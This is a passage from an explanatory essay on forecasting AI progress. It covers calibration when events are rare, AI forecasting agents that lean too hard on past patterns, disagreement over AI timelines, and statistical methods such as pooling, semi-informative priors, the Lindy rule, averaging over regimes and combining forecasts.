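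A good record can also be misleading when the important events are rare. Nuño Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, someone who always says 0% will usually have a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. The *Brier score*, a common penalty for forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 2% is therefore penalised 0.0004 in a quiet year and 0.96 in the year of the catastrophe. Over 49 quiet years and one catastrophe, the accurate forecaster's penalties add up to 0.98 and the other's to 1.00. Fifty years of scores would barely distinguish them, and there is a two-in-three chance that the first twenty years would pass without a catastrophe, leaving the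 0% forecaster with the better score.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become fairly good at forecasting. *ForecastBench* ranks people and AI models by how well they answer questions about future events. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median member of the public ranked second in late 2024, behind only the superforecasters, who are the best human forecasters. A year later, the median member of the public ranked 22nd because many AI models had moved ahead, but the superforecasters still outperformed the models.

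Some of these systems also rely too much on past episodes. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* examines failed forecasts by agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. During 2025 the European Union had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran every two or three months, and the agent gave a 95% chance of another amendment between mid-October and the end of the year, but none came. The September amendment was comprehensive and timed for a legal deadline in October, so the reason for the series of amendments no longer applied. In its notes, the agent mentioned the deadline and suggested that the September package might reduce the need for more, but it dismissed this because a pause would contradict "established patterns".

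In another case, the agent gave a 25% chance that at least 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election, because no mayoral election since 2001 had reached that number. But the 2025 race was competitive, unlike those earlier ones, and about 2.2 million people voted. The agent could also give too much weight to a sudden change. The Argentine peso had fallen 6.5% in the five days before an election, and the agent gave an 85% chance that the fall would reach 8% by the end of the year. The peso recovered after the government won, and ended the year down about 5%.

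These cases don't establish how common the error is, because FutureSearch found them by looking through failures. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 95% will still be wrong one time in twenty. FutureSearch reports seeing this error more often than its opposite but doesn't give a count. Still, the agent's notes on Iran show that it went wrong by giving more weight to the pattern than to evidence it had found that the process behind the pattern had ended.

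### How far apart forecasters are now

METR's report led many people to bring their AI forecasts forward in November 2026. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other revisions, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also notes that many people remain sceptical.

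The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives much later dates.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
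| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Institute's panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Institute's panel, experts | April–May 2026 | Same | 2050 |

The different definitions don't explain the gap very well. Beating the top experts at virtually all tasks seems at least as hard as beating professionals at the 90th percentile, yet Lifland and colleagues give it a substantial chance of happening about twenty years earlier. Timing explains some of the gap, because the panel answered before METR's report and OpenAI's publication of its Navier–Stokes solution. The panel's dates are also conditional on the milestone arriving this century, so they don't reflect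 doubts about whether it will.

The choice of forecasters matters too. Sempere noted in 2023 that Samotsvety, the group he belonged to, expected much more change from AI than the superforecasters the Forecasting Research Institute had chosen for its tournament, though both groups had good records on short-term questions. The wording of questions can also cause problems. The blogger titotal showed that an early question for the institute's LEAP panel asked people to predict how other panel members would judge progress, but the institute had presented the answers as probabilities of the progress itself. The institute corrected this, according to a note to *Introducing LEAP*.

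The record since 2021 is a reason to think that the panel's dates are too late, but that record is mostly about benchmarks, while the panel was asked about whole occupations. Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong if no AI can replace the best human researchers by the end of 2028. The panel's median date of 2050 is harder to test, because in the next twenty years only an early arrival could count heavily against it.

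## Ways to forecast when there are few precedents

Companies and governments have to plan for AI now, long before anyone can check a forecast for 2050. There have been only a few AI winters and growth eras to learn from, but forecasters can also use cases from a wider class, start from an assumption of near-ignorance, weigh several regimes against each other, or reason from causes.

### Borrowing cases from a wider class

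A wider reference class has more cases, but they resemble AI less. *Hierarchical models* offer a compromise called *pooling*. They treat a small group of close cases as part of a larger class, and pull the small group's rate towards the rate of the whole class. A simple version is

estimate = (s + k · m)/(n + k).

Here *s* of the *n* cases in the small group had the outcome in question, *m* is the rate in the larger class, and *k* is how many cases that rate should count for. Laplace's rule of succession is the special case in which *m* is 1/2 and *k* is 2.

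AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) provides a larger set of precedents for one important question, whether AI progress will suddenly jump. The researchers collected historical data on past jumps in technology, estimated the earlier rate of progress, and calculated how many years of progress at that rate each jump equaled. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, equaled 2,085 years of earlier progress in message speed, and nuclear weapons equaled about 7,000 years in energy released per unit of weight. Of the 38 trends surveyed, 12 (32%) had at least one jump that equaled a century or more of progress and clearly departed from the earlier trend.

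Two of the survey's case studies concern AI: chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, and image recognition around the time of AlexNet. Neither had a jump worth even ten years of progress. A forecaster who used only those two cases would estimate a 0% chance of a large jump, which is far too confident. Pooling them with the 32% raises the estimate to 16% if *k* is 2 and 26% if *k* is 10.

A full hierarchical model would estimate *k* from the data, and *k* would be larger the less the rate varied from one area of technology to another. The survey has fewer than two trends for each of its 21 or so areas, which is too few to measure that variation well, so the forecaster has to choose a value for *k*.

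The choice of larger class matters even more. AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and warns that 32% is at best an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a forum post, used a different sample and found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the post guesses, the rate is 4 in 50, or 8%. With that rate, the pooled estimates fall to 4% and 7%.

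The number of jumps also depends on what trend we treat as normal progress. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven jumps of ten years or more if we expect linear or exponential growth, but none if we expect a curve that steepens faster than either. Some jumps are also not separate cases. For example, Columbus's second voyage produced one jump in the speed of messages and another in the speed of military deliveries.

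Finally, the 32% covers each trend's whole recorded history, sometimes centuries, while most AI forecasts cover a decade or less. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, clear jumps per trend per year, which gives about a 1% chance in ten years. It also found that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, which gives a 13% chance in ten new records. Epoch's capabilities index has recently gained ten records in about sixteen months, so forecasting from the rate per record leads to expecting a jump far sooner than using the rate per year.

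### Starting from near-ignorance

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to estimate the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from as little information as possible. He defined AGI as software that can do almost any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had yet built AGI.

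Laplace's rule gives this person a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, after 64 years of failure to 2020. But the rule also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of success within the first year. Davidson considered this far too high and replaced it with a first-year chance based on broad classes of technology, such as ambitious but feasible inventions that a serious field is trying to build. If that chance is 1/N, then after *n* years of failure the chance of success in the next *m* years is

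m/(N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson preferred values from 100 to 1,000, which give from 9% down to 1% for 2036. His central value of 300 gives 4%.

A forecaster also has to choose when to start counting, how quickly failures should lower the estimate, and what counts as an attempt. If an attempt is a fixed percentage increase in training compute instead of a calendar year, the central estimate rises from 4% to 15%, because compute was growing quickly. Davidson combined several versions using intuitive weights and got about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

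One critic, commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial", so it makes no sense to give one a probability. Davidson had already addressed this kind of objection, arguing that the trials don't have to be real because they are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort that AGI might require. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the most important number still rests on loose comparisons.

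The more serious weakness is how much evidence the method ignores. Its calendar-year version counts the six years since 2020 only as six more failures, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%. In those years, AI went from struggling with school mathematics to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Davidson intended his figure as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence, which should by now far outweigh it. One of his conclusions is still useful, though. Decades of failure are weak evidence that AGI is far off, unless someone already had reason in 1956 to expect it to take centuries.

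### How long a trend will last

An even simpler rule predicts how long something will last from its age alone. The physicist J. Richard Gott proposed it in 1993, and a version for ideas and technologies is called the *Lindy effect*. If a trend has lasted *T* years, the chance that it will last at least *t* more is

T/(T + t).

Gott argued that, without evidence to the contrary, we should not assume we are observing a trend at a special moment. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between the trend's start and end, there is a 50% chance that we are in the first half, and so a 50% chance that the trend will continue for at least as long as it already has.

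By this rule, AI's rapid progress has anything from a 50% to an 88% chance of continuing for two more years from late 2026, depending on when it began:

| Start of the trend | Reason for choosing it | Chance of two more years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 88% |
| 2017 | The transformer, the design behind today's language models | 82% |
| 2019 | First model in METR's data | 78% |
| 2022 | ChatGPT | 67% |
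| 2024 | First reasoning models | 50% |

Scott Alexander defended the Lindy rule in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a reply to people who say that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-shaped curve. He agreed that they do, but pointed out that this doesn't show when a trend will flatten. The best approach, he argued, is to understand what drives the trend, as an epidemiologist does with an infection, and anyone who claims no such understanding should use the Lindy rule. If the trend is dated from 2019, the rule gives only a 22% chance that it will end within two years.

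Alexander supported this with cases in which experts repeatedly and wrongly predicted that a trend would level off, such as forecasts of solar power and of falling birth rates. He chose these cases because the predictions had failed, so they don't show how often such predictions fail. Someone arguing the opposite could cite trends that did stop, such as OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for training compute, which was ending when OpenAI described it, or Alexander's own example of the airspeed record, which stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour.

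Alexander accepted that the choice of 2019 was somewhat arbitrary, and Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists landmarks in 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024 that would serve as well. The choice of date also changes which trend is being forecast. If the trend is a doubling of time horizons every seven months since 2019, it has already ended, because Epoch AI and others found that progress sped up around 2024. If the trend is the faster pace since then, it is only about two years old. The trend that has lasted since 2012 is the much vaguer one that AI keeps improving quickly.

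Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argued that Gott's reasoning fails once we know the trend's age. A dog picked at random is equally likely to be in the first or second half of its life, but if we learn that it is fourteen, we know it will almost certainly not reach 28. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. For each of the six older than ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

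Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, replied that Gott never meant the rule for cases like this, in which we already know how long such things last. They imagined a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees two erupting, one for the past few minutes and the other for years. The visitor would be much more surprised to see the second stop in the next few minutes than the first. Caves largely agreed about such cases, and concluded that the rule is the best available when nothing suggests a natural time scale.

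AI does have natural time scales. Data centres take years to plan and build, and companies can't keep multiplying their spending once it approaches the size of the economy. The Lindy rule also assumes that a trend becomes less likely to end as it ages. Under the rule, a two-year-old trend has a 33% chance of ending in the next year, and a 14-year-old one has a 7% chance. American economic expansions since the Second World War show no such decline, so the rule would make an old expansion look safer than it is. If money or electricity is running short, an older AI trend may be more likely to end.

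The rule is also commonly misstated as a claim about the average. Alexander expected the trend to continue "on average" for another seven years, but seven years is the median under this formula. The average is infinite, because a few trends last enormously long. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures (2021)*, a paper on how long alien civilisations might last, explains the same feature of such distributions.

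### Averaging over regimes

Instead of betting that one trend will continue, a forecaster can project several regimes and give each a probability. According to Kinniment and colleagues, the longest time horizon of a public model in November 2026 was about 27 hours. A year later it would be about 270 hours if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, 89 hours if it doubled every seven months, and still 27 hours if progress stopped. The combined forecast depends heavily on the weights:

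| Weight on 3.6 months | Weight on 7 months | Weight on a plateau | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 190 hours | 270 hours |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 130 hours | 89 hours |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 70 hours | 27 hours |

The average can also be a poor summary. With equal weights it is 130 hours, which matches none of the three regimes' forecasts, so it is better to report all three with their probabilities. When Cotra forecast 24 hours in January 2026, she gave about a 60% chance that the answer would lie between 15 and 40 hours. Extending two of the three trends available to her would have given forecasts above that range, so keeping the trends separate would have led her to a much wider range.

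The weights are hard to justify, especially the weight on a plateau. In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau deserved serious consideration. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of METR's 15 leading models and found that its steepest point had passed on 6 June 2025. They said they aimed to expose how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

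The curve was soon out of date. An S-shaped curve of this kind is steepest halfway to its ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's steepest point with a horizon of 138 minutes, so a curve that fits it closely must level off below about 4.6 hours. That same February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR's new set of tasks explains part of the difference, but GPT-5 had a horizon of only 214 minutes on that set, which would still put the ceiling at about seven hours.

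Ge and colleagues also offered a better argument, which doesn't depend on that curve. They modelled ability as the product of two technologies, basic language models and step-by-step reasoning, each of which improves quickly and then levels off. The product can look exponential as long as a new technology takes over when an old one stalls. If this is right, ability will plateau when researchers stop finding new technologies, and forecasters can't tell from the past trend when that will happen.

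The trend can also change partway through the year. If the fast trend continued for six months and then stopped, the horizon would reach 86 hours, almost exactly the same as after a full year with a seven-month doubling time. *postshock (2026)*, which describes software for forecasting after sudden shocks, cites a method that averages over many possible dates and sizes of future breaks. The method still needs assumptions about how often breaks happen, and AI has had very few breaks to base them on.

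Forecasters can quickly correct poor weights with new data. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weights, and six months later the best model has a horizon of 86 hours. If models typically fall about half a doubling above or below the trend, the weight on the fast regime should rise from 33% to 79%. The weight on the seven-month regime should fall to 21%, and that on a plateau to less than 1%.

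### Arguing from causes

All of these methods treat AI as a black box. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argued that this works for tasks AI can already do reasonably well, but not for tasks it can't yet do at all. A well-known 2013 study of automation assumed that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules, which turned out to be wrong once language models were developed. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming, mathematics and answering questions about a text.

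Erdil thought the economist Daron Acemoglu had made the same mistake when he estimated that AI would add only 0.7% to output over ten years. Acemoglu started from studies which found that language models could help with about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and that automation was worth the cost in about 23% of those, which leaves less than 5% of all tasks. Erdil argued that the estimate might suit a cheaper version of the AI of 2024, but that most of the gains will come from tasks those studies did not include.

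Erdil instead asks what a task requires. The human brain shows that about 10²⁴ operations are enough to train a system with human abilities, and the largest AI models passed that level around 2023. So AI lacks a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil assumed that finding one would take between the computing the field had already done, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, his upper limit for evolution's search. He treated the amount needed as equally likely to fall within each factor of ten in that range. Cumulative computing would grow about a thousandfold by 2030, covering three of the fifteen factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then said the true figure should be significantly higher because researchers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

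This calculation uses physical facts to set the limits, but it assumes the same kind of ignorance between them as Laplace's rule. If the upper limit were 10⁴⁰, the chance would be 30% instead of 20%. Other forecasts based on the brain's computing power have differed widely. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil used it to predict human-level AI in 2029, while Cotra's more elaborate 2020 model gave a median date in the early 2050s.

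Arguments from causes are more useful when their key quantities can be measured. The argument that AI will speed up its own development is one example. If AI does a share *f* of research work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI made 80% of the work ten times as fast, research would go 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, research would go only five times as fast. Lifland and colleagues took an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 from METR's report on Anthropic, which means that AI is saving about 41% of the time research would otherwise take. It would have to save 90% for a tenfold speed-up. Forecasters on both sides can therefore track which steps still take as long as before, such as waiting for large experiments to finish. However, Anthropic might respond to a bottleneck by reorganising its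 research.

Anthropic's redactions make this hard for outsiders to track, and METR reports that even its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

### Rules to set in advance

Every method so far leaves the forecaster to choose which larger class, start date and weights to use. It is better to write down these choices before seeing the answers, test the method on past data, and keep the cases where it failed.

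A forecaster should also decide in advance what would count as a break in the trend. For example, the forecaster might conclude that the fast trend has ended if three record-setting models in a row fall more than half a doubling below it. If models scatter around the trend as in the earlier example and their errors are independent, any three models in a row have about a 0.4% chance of triggering a false alarm. With a new model every two months, this rule would typically detect a complete plateau in about six months and a return to seven-month doubling in about eight.

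After a break, the forecaster has to adjust quickly. An *intercept correction* does this by adding the old method's latest error to its next forecast. In the example of a country whose average growth fell from 3% to 1%, the old equation's forecasts were one percentage point too high every year. The correction would have lowered the second-year forecast from 2.5% to 1.5%, the actual growth rate, and would have made the later forecasts exact too. *Forecasting (2020)*, a broad review of forecasting methods, found that simple methods that adapt like this are often hard to beat after a shift.

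But the correction also reacts to noise. If there has been no break and the errors are independent, adding the last error to each forecast makes the typical error 41% larger. This is a good reason to wait for the agreed signal before applying the correction. Another option, from *postshock*, is to estimate the size of the shift from similar series that have been through a comparable shock. This is pooling again, and it works only if such series exist.

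### Combining forecasts

Each method has a different weakness, so it makes sense to use several and average the results. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than fifty years of research and found strong support for this. Its earliest example is a 1906 competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which the median of 787 guesses was within nine pounds of the true weight. Averaging also helps when there are structural breaks, because some methods adapt faster than others.

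Plain averages of forecasts are surprisingly hard to beat. Giving more weight to the most accurate methods should help in theory, but errors in the estimated weights often cancel out the benefit. In M4, a large forecasting competition, an equally weighted average came third among the entries for yearly data. AI forecasters have far shorter records from which to estimate weights, so they have even more reason to weight methods equally. This reasoning applies to methods with their own track records, not to possible futures, so a plateau and a 3.6-month doubling time need not get the same probability.

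Averaging helps much less when the forecasts rely on the same information, as Wang and colleagues note they usually do. If METR's chart were misleading, ten extrapolations of it would all be wrong. Someone who already has one extrapolation would gain more from a forecast based on chip production, or on a benchmark that METR doesn't run, than from a second extrapolation, even if the new forecast were somewhat less accurate by itself.
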